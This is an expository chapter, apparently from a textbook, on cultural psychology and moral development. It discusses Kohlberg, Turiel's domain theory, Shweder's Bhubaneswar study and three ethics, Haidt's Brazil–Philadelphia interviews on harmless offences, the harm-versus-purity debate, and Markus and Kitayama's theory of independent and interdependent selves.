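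The universalists therefore have good evidence that the earlier stages follow a common order. Part of this order is almost inevitable, since nobody can weigh Heinz's good motives against the needs of society before understanding what a motive is. The universalists have much weaker grounds for claiming that moral development everywhere leads towards impartial justice, or that an adult with a lower score has a less mature morality. Their critics have shown that the scale omits or misreads considerations that matter to many adults, but not that children in different cultures start from entirely different kinds of reasoning.

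Even the description of the early stages may need correction, though. Kohlberg thought that young children reason as individuals who do not yet identify with a family or community. *The development of moral reasoning in urban high social class families*, a study from Gujarat in western India, followed two groups of children, aged about eight and eleven at the start, for more than four years and classified their moral concepts without using Kohlberg's scale. The children appealed to duty prominently at every age, which suggests that they saw themselves as members of a group early on. But an eight-year-old who talks about duty may mean only that her parents will be angry, so this finding alone does not contradict Kohlberg's account.

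## Moral rules in a Hindu temple town and in Chicago

Kohlberg believed that young children judge acts only by whether adults punish them, which implied that they can't tell moral rules from other rules. His former student Elliot Turiel doubted this, and in the 1970s he began asking young children about different kinds of rules. Richard Shweder suspected that cultures draw the line between morality and convention in different places, so he adapted Turiel's questions and took them to Bhubaneswar, a temple town in eastern India.

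### Turiel's domains

Turiel and his colleagues hold that people sort social acts into three domains. The moral domain covers acts that people treat as wrong everywhere and believe others may rightly interfere with. Turiel argued that these acts harm people, treat them unjustly or violate their rights. The conventional domain covers acts governed by social conventions, such as school uniform rules, which help a group to coordinate. A convention binds only where a group has adopted it, and the group can change it by agreement. The personal domain covers acts that mainly affect the person who does them, such as what a teenager wears at the weekend, and people see these as nobody else's business.

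An interviewer finds out how a child classifies an act by telling a short story about it and asking whether it was wrong. If the child says yes, the interviewer asks whether it would still be wrong if the head teacher said there was no rule against it, or if it happened at another school or in another country. The interviewer also asks the child for reasons. A child who thinks that pushing someone off a swing is wrong in all these cases treats it as a moral matter. If she says that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine at a school that allowed it, she treats that rule as a convention.

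Most children judge two kinds of wrongdoing differently by their fourth birthday, according to *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They say that hitting and stealing would be wrong whatever the rules were, usually because of the harm, but that chewing gum in class or calling a teacher by her first name is wrong because of rules, expectations or punishment. These results were strong evidence against Kohlberg's account of early childhood.

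Turiel also described how children might work out for themselves that hitting is wrong. A girl sees a boy push another child off a swing and hit him. She compares this with what would have happened if nobody had hit anyone, prefers the second, and concludes that people should not hit each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "it would be better if he were unhurt" does not imply that people ought not to hit, and that Turiel does not explain where the child gets the missing premise. Cultural psychologists think she gets much of it from other people.

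### Thirty-nine practices

For *Culture and moral development*, Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller interviewed adults and children aged five to thirteen in Bhubaneswar and Chicago. The Bhubaneswar participants were orthodox Hindus who lived around a temple some nine hundred years old. Some were Brahmans, the priestly caste at the top of the traditional hierarchy, and others came from "Untouchable" castes at the bottom, whose touch higher castes regarded as polluting. The American families were Christians and Jews from Hyde Park, the neighbourhood around the University of Chicago. The researchers interviewed 180 children and 60 adults in Hyde Park, the same number of Brahmans, and 120 Untouchables.

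Each person judged 39 acts, which the researchers had chosen after fieldwork in the town. The acts concerned food, dress, forms of address, funerals, begging, promises and violence in the home, among other things. The interviewers asked how serious each breach was, whether people could change the rule, and whether it applied elsewhere. They also asked whether someone should stop or punish the offender.

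In one story, an eldest son had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father died. The Americans saw nothing wrong with this, but Brahman children between eight and ten ranked it as the most serious of the 39 acts. In another story, a widow ate fish two or three times a week. The Americans again had no objection, while the Indians thought it a grave wrong that no change of rules could make right. People in Bhubaneswar generally judged many breaches of rules about food and mourning more severely than acts that Turiel would consider plainly immoral.

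Both groups condemned a man who walked up to a sleeping dog and kicked it, and both treated this as a moral matter. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong, but they differ over whether people may use force to defend their honour or because someone in authority has ordered it. The Indians and Americans had a similar disagreement about a husband who told his wife he would beat her if she went to the cinema again without informing him, and did so when she went. The Americans condemned him, while the Indians mostly did not.

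Shweder and his colleagues concluded that people in Bhubaneswar make little or no use of the idea of convention when they talk about morality, because they see the social order itself as a moral order. This conclusion challenges Kohlberg as well as Turiel. Kohlberg thought that people first understand obligation as social agreement and only later, if ever, as something independent of it. But the Indian children, like the adults, treated the town's rules as more than an agreement, and by about age ten the children in each city judged much as its adults did.

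All the Indian groups gave such answers, including the Untouchables, so it is less likely that the researchers recorded only the views of the caste that benefited most from the rules. However, a person from a low caste may have good reasons to give a visitor the respectable answer, just as Luria's villagers had reasons to be careful with educated outsiders.

### How a practice could teach a rule

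Shweder's team explained their results with a "social communication" theory of moral development, in which children learn what is moral from the comments, commands and punishments of the people around them. The team called these people "local guardians of the moral order". They are mostly parents, older relatives and neighbours, and much of their teaching is unintentional.

Suppose a boy in Bhubaneswar offers some of his fish to his widowed aunt, and his grandmother snatches it away and says that it would be a sin. He learns that fish is forbidden to his aunt but not to him, that the matter is serious, and that other people may step in. Nobody tells him that the rule is local or that widows elsewhere eat what they like. An American boy whose mother says "we take our shoes off in this house" learns both the rule and that it is a rule of that house. If adults present most rules without saying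 that they are local, children have little reason to think of them as conventions.

Domain theorists object that this account portrays children as too passive and communities as too harmonious. In *Moral Development in Culture*, Wainryb argues that cultural psychologists treat culture as passed from the top down and eventually shared by everyone. In her view, people reflect on the practices they grow up with and often disagree about them, partly because those with less power have different experiences and goals. The boy might ask why his uncle, who is also widowed, may eat fish. Women can follow a rule for years and still think it unfair, as Wainryb and Turiel found among the Druze.

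The social communication theory allows for rule-breaking, since part of the guardians' role is to respond to it. It does less well at explaining why someone who has heard only the guardians' view would reject it. Turiel's theory explains this more easily, because anybody can notice that a rule hurts her, but it does not explain how so many people came to agree about haircuts.

### Who sleeps by whom

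Interviewers can only ask about rules they have thought of, and people may not be able to state the rules they live by, so Shweder also tried to work out people's moral priorities from what they did. Shweder, Jensen and Goldstein (1995), in *Who sleeps by whom revisited*, argue that when a family decides who sleeps beside whom, it expresses some of its community's deepest moral ideals and puts them into practice.

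In an article in *Items & Issues* (2000), Shweder describes how his team recorded where everyone slept on a single night in 160 households in Bhubaneswar. There was no fixed pattern across the town. In one household, the father slept with his six-year-old daughter, and the mother with a son of four and a daughter of three. In another, the father slept alone, and the mother slept with her daughters, aged fourteen and eight, and her son of three. The researchers first had to rule out lack of space, because a family with one room may have no choice. They then looked for a few ideas about what is good that would explain most of the arrangements. The ideas they settled on were avoiding incest, protecting the vulnerable, guarding the chastity of women and girls, and respecting superiors.

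A rough count for the second household shows how such ideas could lead to a particular sleeping arrangement. Five people can divide themselves into sleeping groups in 52 ways, from all together to all alone. If a father may not sleep beside a daughter of fourteen, 37 ways remain. If an unmarried girl of that age must also have an adult beside her, she has to sleep with her mother, and the father cannot join them, which leaves 10. If the two younger children each need an adult nearby, 4 remain. If the father's rank also entitles him to sleep apart, the only arrangement left is the one this family chose.

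In this example, the husband and wife sleep apart, although no rule requires it, because their daughter has to be with her mother and may not be with her father. A couple who thought their own privacy more important would have had to put the girl somewhere else. A researcher can learn a family's priorities by looking at what it chooses when it cannot have everything it values at once, without asking anyone to explain their principles.

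The first household fits less well. The father slept beside his six-year-old, so he did not have a bed of his own despite his rank. Perhaps respect does not require sleeping alone, or perhaps it takes lower priority when a mother has three small children to look after. A researcher who adjusts the rules for each family can explain any arrangement, so the list is informative only if the same few ideas, in the same order, fit many households. Shweder reports that his model accounted for most of the choices in the sample. But sleeping patterns alone cannot show that parents would think other arrangements wrong in Chicago. To find that out, a researcher still has to ask them questions like Turiel's.

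### The three ethics

By 1990 Shweder had a more general account of what Turiel's definition left out. He proposed that people talk about morality in three ways, and cultures rely on each to different degrees. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias summarise these three ethics and the idea of the self that belongs to each.

| Ethic | What a person is | What morality is for | What it asks about the widow who eats fish |
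|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | An individual with preferences | Protecting choice, welfare and rights | Does she hurt anyone, and who has a right to stop her? |
| Community | The holder of a role in a shared enterprise | Fulfilling duties and showing respect | What does a widow owe her husband and his family? |
| Divinity | A spiritual being who can become purer or more polluted | Attaining purity and sanctity | Does this food degrade her? |

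Turiel's moral domain is close to the first row. If Shweder is right, Turiel defined all of morality by the ethic that Western secular societies have developed most fully. The last column is only an illustration, but it shows why people may talk past each other about the widow, since establishing that she hurts nobody answers only one of the three questions.

Lene Jensen, who had worked on the sleeping study, wrote a manual for sorting people's moral reasons into the three ethics of autonomy, community and divinity. She interviewed 80 adults in India and the United States, some religiously liberal and some conservative, about issues such as divorce and suicide during a terminal illness. She found few differences between the two countries. In both, conservatives appealed to divinity more than liberals did, liberals appealed more to autonomy, and the two groups appealed to community about equally.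 A conservative Hindu and a conservative American both said that only God may take a life, while liberals in both countries talked about unbearable pain.

This result suggests that the Bhubaneswar study was partly a comparison between the devout and the less devout, since Shweder compared orthodox Hindus living beside a temple with families living beside a secular university. An interviewer might have found less contrast between the temple neighbourhood and a religiously conservative American town, though the two would probably still have differed about eating fish. The three ethics seem useful for describing how people reason, but "Indian" and "American" may be poor labels for the groups that reason differently.

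Moral reasoning also varies among Indian children. Pandya, Jensen and Bhangaokar (2023), in *Moral reasoning among children in India*, studied 144 children in middle childhood and early adolescence, from families of high and low social class. The older children used the ethic of community more than the younger ones because they had a rich vocabulary of Indian concepts of duty. The younger children already used the ethic of divinity. Jensen had expected children to use this ethic little in places where people think of God as remote and abstract, so the finding fits the idea that children take it up early where religion is part of daily routine.

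The richer children used the ethic of autonomy more than the poorer ones, and they described people as independent individuals with inner lives. When poorer children used it, they talked about the fear of being hit. The same ethic can therefore contain different ideas of the self, and a researcher who counted only how often each group appealed to autonomy would miss the difference. A child who says she must obey because her father will beat her is concerned with her own welfare, which puts her answer under autonomy, but she is hardly describing herself as free to choose. On Kohlberg's scale, her answer would belong to stage 1.

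### Different facts or different morals

The Bhubaneswar study appeared in Kagan and Lamb's *The Emergence of Morality in Young Children* (1987), along with a long reply by Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig. They argued that Shweder had compared acts that meant different things in the two cities. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish is a "hot" food that stimulates sexual appetite. A widow who ate it would be likely to have sex, which would offend her dead husband's spirit and cause great suffering. People there also believed that if a son ate chicken the day after his father died, the father's soul would not receive salvation. Shweder had reported this belief in an earlier paper.

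This applies the universalist argument about untended graves to Shweder's own cases. A woman in Hyde Park who came to believe that a widow's dinner tormented her dead husband might well condemn it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the case with American disagreements over abortion. Many of the students Turiel later interviewed said that abortion was wrong because it harms the unborn child, and people who see no victim judge it differently.

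The argument is strongest for the son, because he deprives his father of something very valuable, and one can describe that loss without mentioning any rule about how sons should behave. It is weaker for the widow, because a dead husband who takes offence when she has sex presumably believes that she still owes him fidelity. If she owed him nothing, he might be jealous, but she would not be wronging him. So the supposed fact about his spirit already contains a moral idea about marriage, which belongs to Shweder's ethic of community. An interviewer could test this by asking whether a widower who eats fish offends his dead wife. If the answer is no, the belief that spirits suffer is not enough to explain the rule.

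The case of the beaten wife is even harder to explain as a disagreement about facts. Everyone in both cities must have known that the beating hurt her. A universalist might say that the Indians saw it as a deserved punishment, much as some parents see smacking a child. But people who think a husband may punish his wife have a different view of what spouses owe each other.

Turiel, Killen and Helwig also objected to Shweder's interview questions. Shweder had found little conventional thinking even in Chicago, whereas Turiel's group had repeatedly found a good deal of it among Americans. This suggested that Shweder's questions made rules look more moral than people thought they were. If so, the near absence of conventional thinking in Bhubaneswar may have been a floor effect, meaning that the interviews were too insensitive to detect the conventional thinking that existed. As Haidt and colleagues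 explain the objection, Indians may think less in terms of convention than Americans do, but better questions might have uncovered more of it in both places.

The question about punishment is probably a poor test of whether people see a rule as moral. A school may punish a boy for wearing jeans instead of his uniform without anyone concluding that jeans are wrong everywhere. For this reason, domain theorists do not use punishment to separate morals from conventions. Answers to the questions they prefer also sometimes conflict. When Larry Nucci and Turiel interviewed orthodox Jewish children, the children said that no authority could change certain religious rules, but also that the rules did not apply to everyone. This pair of answers fits neither domain, and combining them into one score would hide the conflict.

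This second objection seriously weakens the claim that Bhubaneswar has almost no conventions, but it does less to weaken the comparison between the cities. Both groups answered the same questions, so if the questions exaggerated moral thinking, they should have done so in Chicago too, and the Americans still saw nothing wrong with the haircut. Turiel's colleagues have since found the distinction between morality and convention in several non-Western countries, but mostly with familiar childhood misdeeds such as hitting. These studies show that people elsewhere have the idea of a convention, but not whether they would consider a widow's diet a matter of morality or convention.

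The interviews show that orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar condemned as serious wrongs acts that their counterparts in Hyde Park did not mind, and that the two groups agreed about some plain cruelties. They cannot show why the groups differed, because a person may believe that an act harms a spirit and also think it would be wrong even if it harmed no one. An interviewer could find out by asking the same people to suppose that the husband's spirit did not mind. Turiel's explanation would be right about the widow's case if most of them then excused her, and wrong if they still condemned her.

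Part of the dispute is about what the word "moral" should mean, which interviews cannot settle. In 1991 Turiel and two colleagues reported that many American students thought incest was wrong in every country, regardless of the law, which is the pattern of answers that marks a moral judgement. Yet the students typically appealed to custom, religion or what is natural, and did not mention harm, justice or rights. Turiel's team considered calling these judgements moral but decided against it. They may have had good reasons for using the word narrowly. But if they count a judgement as moral only when it concerns harm, justice or rights, then the claim that all moral judgements concern these things is true by definition, and no answer from the Hindus of Bhubaneswar could have refuted it.

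Researchers can find out whether people condemn acts that they themselves consider harmless. Shweder's critics had inferred what his informants believed about harm largely from accounts of local beliefs. Jonathan Haidt, then a graduate student, designed an experiment in Brazil and Philadelphia in which interviewers asked each person directly whether anyone had been hurt.

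## Harmless offences judged in Brazil and Philadelphia

Haidt wrote stories about offensive but harmless acts to answer the objection that people in Bhubaneswar had condemned acts they believed were harmful. He worked with Silvia Koller in Porto Alegre and Maria Dias in Recife.

Haidt's dissertation, *Moral Judgment, Affect, and Culture* (1992), set out what earlier theories implied about harmless offences. Turiel's theory implied that people of any age or country who saw no victim would treat the act as a personal matter or a breach of convention. Kohlberg's implied that only people who reason at stage 5 would care whether there was a victim, because people at stages 3 and 4 value their group's norms for their own sake. Piaget thought that children below about twelve or thirteen regard rules as sacred and unchangeable. Shweder's work suggested that judgments would depend on the community.

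### The stories and the six questions

Haidt and colleagues interviewed 360 people in Recife, Porto Alegre and Philadelphia. They divided them into twelve groups of 30, one for each combination of city, social class (high or low) and age group (children or adults). Recife is in Brazil's poor, tropical northeast and Porto Alegre is in its wealthy far south. The researchers expected Philadelphia to be the most "westernised" of the three cities. The children were 10 to 12 years old, and the high-status children went to private schools while the low-status children went to public ones. The adults were 19 to 26, and all the high-status adults were university students. The researchers found low-status adults outside a McDonald's in West Philadelphia, at a night school in Recife, and among the maids, gardeners and other manual workers at the students' homes in Porto Alegre.

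The adults heard five stories about harmless but offensive acts:

- a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags;
- a son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, but is too busy to do it;
- a family cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it;
- a brother and sister kiss passionately in secret;
- a man has sex with a dead chicken from the supermarket, then cooks and eats it.

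Children did not hear the last story. The Philadelphia Board of Education also refused to let public school pupils hear about the kissing siblings, so those pupils heard instead about a boy who makes himself vomit to eat more sweets. For comparison, everyone judged a girl who pushes a boy off a swing, a boy who ignores his school's uniform rule, and a man who always eats with his hands.

After each story the interviewer asked how wrong the act was, why, whether anyone was hurt, whether it would bother the person to see it, and whether someone should stop or punish the actor. For the sixth question, the interviewer described one country where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were all right. People who called one custom bad were universalising their judgement. The last two questions together tested whether people saw the act as a moral matter.

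Asking whether anyone was hurt addressed Turiel's account of morality. If a man in Recife says that eating the dog is wrong in every country because the meat could poison the children, Turiel can easily explain his judgement. But if the man condemns it everywhere while saying that nobody is hurt, Turiel's account does not cover what he objects to.

### What the adults said

The table shows how often adults in each group gave each answer, as an average percentage of the five stories. The "filtered" columns include only cases in which the person said both that nobody was hurt and that the act would bother them.

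| Adults | Someone hurt | Wrong everywhere | Wrong everywhere, filtered | Stop or punish | Stop or punish, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low status | 40 | 70 | 76 | 63 | 65 |
| Recife, high status | 41 | 26 | 33 | 35 | 47 |
| Porto Alegre, low status | 51 | 64 | 79 | 57 | 60 |
| Porto Alegre, high status | 35 | 29 | 28 | 34 | 41 |
| Philadelphia, low status | 34 | 63 | 60 | 63 | 78 |
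| Philadelphia, high status | 28 | 14 | 10 | 19 | 16 |

Perceived harm did not differ reliably between classes or cities. Most people who mentioned harm meant that the actors might hurt themselves, for instance by feeling guilty or falling ill. People named another victim, such as the country or the mother's spirit, in only 13 per cent of cases. The kissing siblings were the exception, because most adults thought someone might be harmed.

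With the harmful and inoffensive cases filtered out, low-status adults in the two Brazilian cities universalised slightly more often than before, and those in Philadelphia did so nearly as often. If Turiel was right, the filter should have removed most of the condemnation. The difference between the classes also remained large. These figures exclude about a quarter of the adults, who had no answers that passed the filter.

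The broken promise is a weak example of a harmless offence because Turiel's moral domain includes rights, and a mother who was promised visits arguably has a right to them, even if she can no longer be hurt. When people said that the son was wrong "because he broke his promise", the researchers could not tell whether they were thinking of a contract, a family duty or just a rule. The dog story avoids this difficulty and shows the same pattern. In each city, about 60 per cent of low-status adults said eating the dog was wrong everywhere, compared with 13 per cent of students in Recife, 17 per cent in Porto Alegre and 7 per cent in Philadelphia.

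Students may also be reluctant to criticise foreign customs in general. Only half the students in Recife, and two-thirds of those in Philadelphia, condemned a foreign custom of pushing children off swings. This reluctance probably explains part of the class difference in Recife. It explains less in Philadelphia, where students condemned the offensive acts as foreign customs much less often than they condemned the swing custom (14 per cent against 67), while low-status participants condemned them nearly as often (63 against 87). The classes also differed on whether the actor should be stopped or punished, a question that does not mention foreign countries.

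### Class, city and race

On average, low-status adults universalised about 43 percentage points more often than students in the same city. The difference between the strictest and the most permissive city was only about 10 points and could have been due to chance. The city difference was statistically reliable only in the filtered answers to the question about customs, and city had no reliable effect on whether adults wanted to stop or punish the actor. So among adults there is strong evidence for a class difference and weak evidence for a difference between Brazil and the United States.

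A psychologist who had interviewed only students would have found that morality was fairly similar across the three cities. Haidt and colleagues conclude that research on students exaggerates cultural uniformity. They treat social classes as communities with their own customs and beliefs, and note that people from different classes may live near each other but rarely mix. This fits how sociocultural psychologists use the word "culture", but it leaves open which aspects of class matter.

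In Philadelphia, all the high-status participants were white and all the low-status participants were Black, so the researchers could not separate class from race. Recife had a similar overlap, with high-status people mainly of European ancestry and low-status people mainly of African ancestry. Everyone interviewed in Porto Alegre was white, but the class difference there was still 35 points, so race cannot explain the whole pattern. Religion may have contributed in Philadelphia, because the low-status groups were mostly Baptist while the students were evenly divided among Jews, Protestants and Catholics. It is less likely to explain the Brazilian results, because nearly all the Brazilians were Catholic.

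Haidt and colleagues reply that no two real communities differ in class alone, and that their main aim was to find out whether harm could account for everyone's judgements. This defends their test of Turiel's theory well, but it doesn't explain why the classes differed. Money, schooling, student life and much else could each explain it. The researchers themselves mention early evidence that students' morality may broaden again after they leave university.

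### The children's answers

The children's answers differed by city as well as by social class. In Recife, low-status children universalised their condemnation in 93 per cent of the stories and high-status children in 82 per cent. The figures were 86 and 58 per cent in Porto Alegre, and 72 and 25 per cent in Philadelphia. Because these children were from ordinary schoolrooms, the class difference cannot come only from university life or from the uneven ways the researchers recruited adults.

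In pilot interviews, many children said that eating with one's hands was wrong in every country, and the researchers suspected that they were trying to look good. The researchers therefore began each child's interview with examples of foreign food habits that were fine and of a custom, slavery, that was not. This did not help much in Recife, where 80 per cent of the low-status children still said that eating with one's hands was wrong everywhere, and 87 per cent said the same about ignoring the uniform rule. Their answers about the dog are therefore weak evidence of how they judged harmless offences in particular. The low-status children in Philadelphia gave more informative answers. Only 27 per cent of them universalised the rule about eating with one's hands, but 80 per cent universalised the one about the dog. They clearly understood what a convention was and did not think the rule against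 eating a pet was one.

On the stories that both age groups had heard, children universalised in 69 per cent of cases and adults in 39 per cent, although the children were no more likely to see a victim. Piaget would have expected this, but Turiel and Shweder would not, because both had found that ten-year-olds judged much as the adults around them did. Kohlberg could also explain the class difference, by saying that people with less schooling were at a conventional stage and so did not look for a victim. The experiment therefore counts much more against Turiel's theory than against Kohlberg's. But Kohlberg's explanation treats condemning a harmless act as less mature than tolerating it, and nothing in these interviews supports that.

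### From feelings to intuitions

Haidt and colleagues then compared two predictors of whether someone would universalise: whether they thought anyone was hurt and whether the act would bother them. Among the students and the high-status Philadelphia children, the answer about harm matched the verdict in 66 per cent of stories, and the answer about being bothered matched it in 55 per cent. Among the seven groups that mostly condemned the acts, the figures were 56 per cent for harm and 70 per cent for being bothered.

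The researchers concluded that feelings of disgust or disrespect can lead people to condemn an act, and that culture affects whether people accept such feelings as a reason to condemn it. Adults in Philadelphia were more likely than Brazilians to say that the acts would bother them, yet the students among them were the most permissive group. They seem to have learned that being disgusted by what someone does in private gives them no right to call it wrong.

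This comparison does not show that the feeling came first, because someone who already thinks it wrong to eat a pet will probably be bothered by the sight of it. But Haidt and colleagues had other reasons to suspect that people often invent the harm afterwards. One child, struggling to explain why the woman should not clean with the flag, said that it might clog the drain. They also cited experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, in which people refused to sip juice that had touched a cockroach even after he assured them that the insect was sterile.

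Haidt later developed this suspicion into a general theory, the social intuitionist model. Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues describe the interviews behind it in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (2022). Haidt asked people why it would be wrong for a brother and sister to have loving, consensual sex. When they mentioned deformed children, the interviewer reminded them that the couple had used contraception. Eventually people ran out of reasons but did not change their minds, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding. He argued that people usually judge by quick intuition, then reason mainly to justify the judgement.

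However, people can fail to defend a reason that really did move them. Someone may lose an argument about vaccines and still have based her decision on the risk. People may also doubt that contraception always works, whatever the interviewer says. The evidence that disgust itself causes condemnation has also weakened. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis which found that unrelated disgust, such as from a bad smell, does not make people condemn acts more. This is evidence against the idea that any kind of disgust increases condemnation, but not against Haidt's original suggestion, which concerned disgust at the act itself.

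### Whether people see a victim after all

Kurt Gray and his collaborators accept that moral judgement is often intuitive but argue that the intuition is a perception of harm. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017), they reject the idea that people intuitively see some wrongs as harmless. On their account, people compare an act with a template in which someone intentionally damages a vulnerable victim, and the closer the match, the more they condemn the act. The harm need only be perceived, so a person who condemns the siblings may see damage to them, their parents or society where a researcher sees none.

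*Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, by Schein, Ritter and Gray, reports three studies in which people who found an act more disgusting also condemned it more. The link often disappeared once the researchers controlled for how harmful people thought the act was, even for offences that psychologists had designed to be harmless. Pratt and colleagues describe an earlier study about defiling a dead animal, in which 35 per cent of participants said the act could harm the person who did it and 40 per cent said it could harm the animal.

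Pratt's team ran five studies of health with 2,055 participants. In one, 700 American adults said how far they saw health as a moral issue and how much harm they thought unhealthy people did to themselves, to particular others and to society. Only perceived harm to others predicted moralising, and it accounted for a quarter of the variation. In two experiments that varied how much a health behaviour harmed other people, participants moralised the behaviour more when it did more harm. Disgust had no separate effect in the experiment that tested it.

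These experiments show that harm can turn a private matter into a moral one, but health is an easy case for the theory because illness clearly hurts people. Pratt's survey also makes Haidt's results harder to explain, because most of the harm people mentioned in Brazil and Philadelphia was harm to the actor, which did not predict moralising in the survey. If the same is true of eating a dog, the few people who worried about the family's health did not give the main reason for condemning it.

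People may also perceive harm because they have already condemned an act. Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla, in *Anger, disgust and presumption of harm in reaction to taboo breaking behaviours*, told people about taboo violations and described some as harmless and involving nobody else. People still presumed that others were harmed, and angrier people did so more. In two further experiments, participants presumed symbolic harm only when they did not have to do a second mental task at the same time. If perceiving a victim takes spare attention, then at least some perceived harms are more likely to follow from the judgement than to cause it.

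### Whether purity is one thing

Shweder's ethic of divinity also became the basis for "purity" in moral foundations theory. The theory, which Haidt developed with others, describes purity as a separate mental mechanism linked to disgust. Gray and DiMaggio's team reviewed 158 papers that defined moral purity and found about nine meanings, including avoiding germs, controlling one's desires, keeping the natural order and respecting God. All but six papers combined more than one meaning, and three-quarters defined purity, explicitly or implicitly, by contrasting it with harm. The reviewers point out that "not harm" is a poor definition because it doesn't specify what purity is.

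They also report that people's ratings of how impure and how harmful an act is are so closely correlated (above 0.86) that the two hardly seem distinct. But ratings of impurity and immorality are about as closely correlated. People may give anything they disapprove of a high score on every negative scale, in which case the correlations cannot show which perception came first. The criticism of the definitions is more damaging, though mainly to the claim about a mental mechanism. Gray and colleagues accept that purity is a loose set of themes in how people talk about morality, which is close to how Shweder had used divinity. In Haidt's interviews, people rarely mentioned it except when they discussed the chicken.

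Other psychologists think Gray relies too heavily on harm to explain moral judgment. Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) object that his theory seems to imply that an act can offend people morally only if they think it causes suffering. Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014), in *Purity matters more than harm in moral judgments of suicide*, reply to him that although suicide obviously causes a bereaved family terrible suffering, concerns about purity do more than concerns about harm to explain why people think it wrong.

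The newer work gives culture a larger role in what counts as harm. In *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, Gray and Pratt (2024) argue that people everywhere build perceptions of harm from intention, causation and suffering, but that these perceptions depend on cultural context. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues report twelve studies in which Americans disagreed about who is especially vulnerable to harm. The possible victims included the environment and "the Divine". Changing people's assumptions about who was vulnerable also changed their moral judgements.

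Gray's side and Shweder's still disagree about how to interpret someone who condemns an act but says that nobody was hurt. If researchers count an insult to God or to a flag as harm, they can find a victim in almost any offence, and "harm" becomes as loose a term as "purity". Gray's claim that moral condemnation depends on perceived harm remains testable only if researchers measure perceived harm separately from disapproval, or change perceived harm and see whether disapproval changes too, as Pratt and Womick did.

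Another approach is to test whether people judge harm and purity offences by different rules. Some psychologists have argued that intentions matter less for purity, so that people forgive a man who hurts his sister by accident more readily than one who unknowingly sleeps with her. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026), a preregistered replication and meta-analysis, tests this idea against the possibility that the stories differ in severity and weirdness. In *The Evaluation of Harm and Purity Transgressions*, Adetula and colleagues (2026) tested a related hypothesis in several African communities, that people care about the amount of harm but react to even a trace of impurity. Purity stories, one of which describes a man having sex with a chicken, are hard to match with harm stories for seriousness and strangeness, but unless they are matched, neither kind of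 difference is evidence that purity is a separate concern.

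## The interdependent self and the duty to help

Haidt and Shweder mostly asked about what people should not do. Communities may also disagree about what people must do for one another, including whether refusing to help a friend is wrong or merely ungenerous. In Shweder's ethic of community, a person is above all the holder of a role with duties. If people see themselves this way, it should affect how they think and feel as well as what they condemn. Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama proposed a theory of how it does.

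### Two ways of understanding oneself

In *Culture and the Self*, Markus and Kitayama (1991) say they think people everywhere know that their bodies are separate from other people's, and that they have thoughts and feelings nobody else can observe directly. But people differ in how far they see themselves as separate from others or connected with them. Markus and Kitayama call this view of oneself in relation to others a self-construal.

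Someone with an independent self-construal explains her behavior mainly by her own abilities, preferences and feelings. She sees these as fairly stable, and tries to discover and express what is distinctive about her. Someone with an interdependent self-construal explains his behavior mainly by the thoughts, feelings and expectations of the people he is dealing with. He has opinions and abilities too, but he expects them to vary with the situation and sees controlling them as a sign of maturity. Markus and Kitayama associated the first view with the United States and Western Europe. Their main example of the second was Japan, but they also attributed it to other Asian cultures, Africa, Latin America and much of southern Europe.

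They illustrate the difference with a sandwich. An American host asks his friend Tom what he would like, and Tom says turkey. A Japanese guest might be at a loss if asked the same question, because he expects a good host to know already. A good Japanese host would instead say that he had made a turkey sandwich because he remembered the guest saying last week that he preferred turkey to beef. Both hosts care about what the guest likes, but the Japanese host is expected to have noticed it beforehand.

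On this account, people with interdependent selves still have a will of their own. Adjusting to others takes a good deal of self-control, which they exercise mainly over their own desires. They attend closely to family, colleagues and other members of their in-group, but may treat outsiders quite differently.

The theory makes predictions about thought, emotion and motivation:

| | Independent self | Interdependent self |
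|---|---|---|
| Thought | Knows people mainly by their lasting traits | Knows people mainly through particular relationships and situations |
| Emotion | More often expresses anger, frustration and pride, which concern one's own goals and abilities | More often expresses sympathy, shame and closeness, which concern another person |
| Motivation | Wants to act in ways that express inner qualities | Wants to act in ways that strengthen ties and meet obligations |

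Two students might work equally hard to get into the same college, one to prove her ability and the other for her family's sake, so researchers cannot infer the motive from the behaviour alone.

Markus and Kitayama cite earlier surveys to support their predictions about emotion. Japanese students said they felt anger mainly around strangers, while Americans and Western Europeans felt it mainly around people close to them. When Chinese participants described what made them angry, they were more likely than Americans to mention a wrong done to someone else, such as a man on a bus who would not give his seat to an old woman. Americans most often reported guilt over breaking a law or moral principle, while Chinese participants most often reported guilt over hurting someone's feelings. These results fit the theory, but Markus and Kitayama knew of them when they wrote it, so the results are weaker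 evidence than a successful prediction would be.

### Descriptions of the self and of others

In 1989 Steven Cousins compared how American and Japanese high school and college students described themselves. He first gave them the Twenty Statements Test, which asks "Who am I?" twenty times. The Americans often answered with traits, such as "I am optimistic". The Japanese gave more concrete answers about activities and roles, such as playing tennis at the weekend. Cousins then asked the students to describe themselves at home, at school and with friends. This time the Japanese used traits more than the Americans did, and the Americans qualified their answers, saying for example that they were "sometimes lazy at home".

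The reversal shows that the Japanese students could describe their own characters, but they seem to have found it odd to do so without knowing who else was there. Luria might have learned more from the villager who told him to "ask others" by asking what the man was like with his brothers. The Americans' qualifications suggest that a person who says "I am lazy" means it to apply everywhere unless she says otherwise.

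Shweder and Edmund Bourne asked Indians and Americans to describe close acquaintances, and found that 46 per cent of the American descriptions mentioned no context, compared with 20 per cent of the Indian ones. An Indian might say that a man "behaves properly with guests but feels sorry if money is spent on them", where an American would call him stingy. Lack of schooling does not explain the difference, because Indians of every social class and level of education, including those who could not read, tended to describe people in context.

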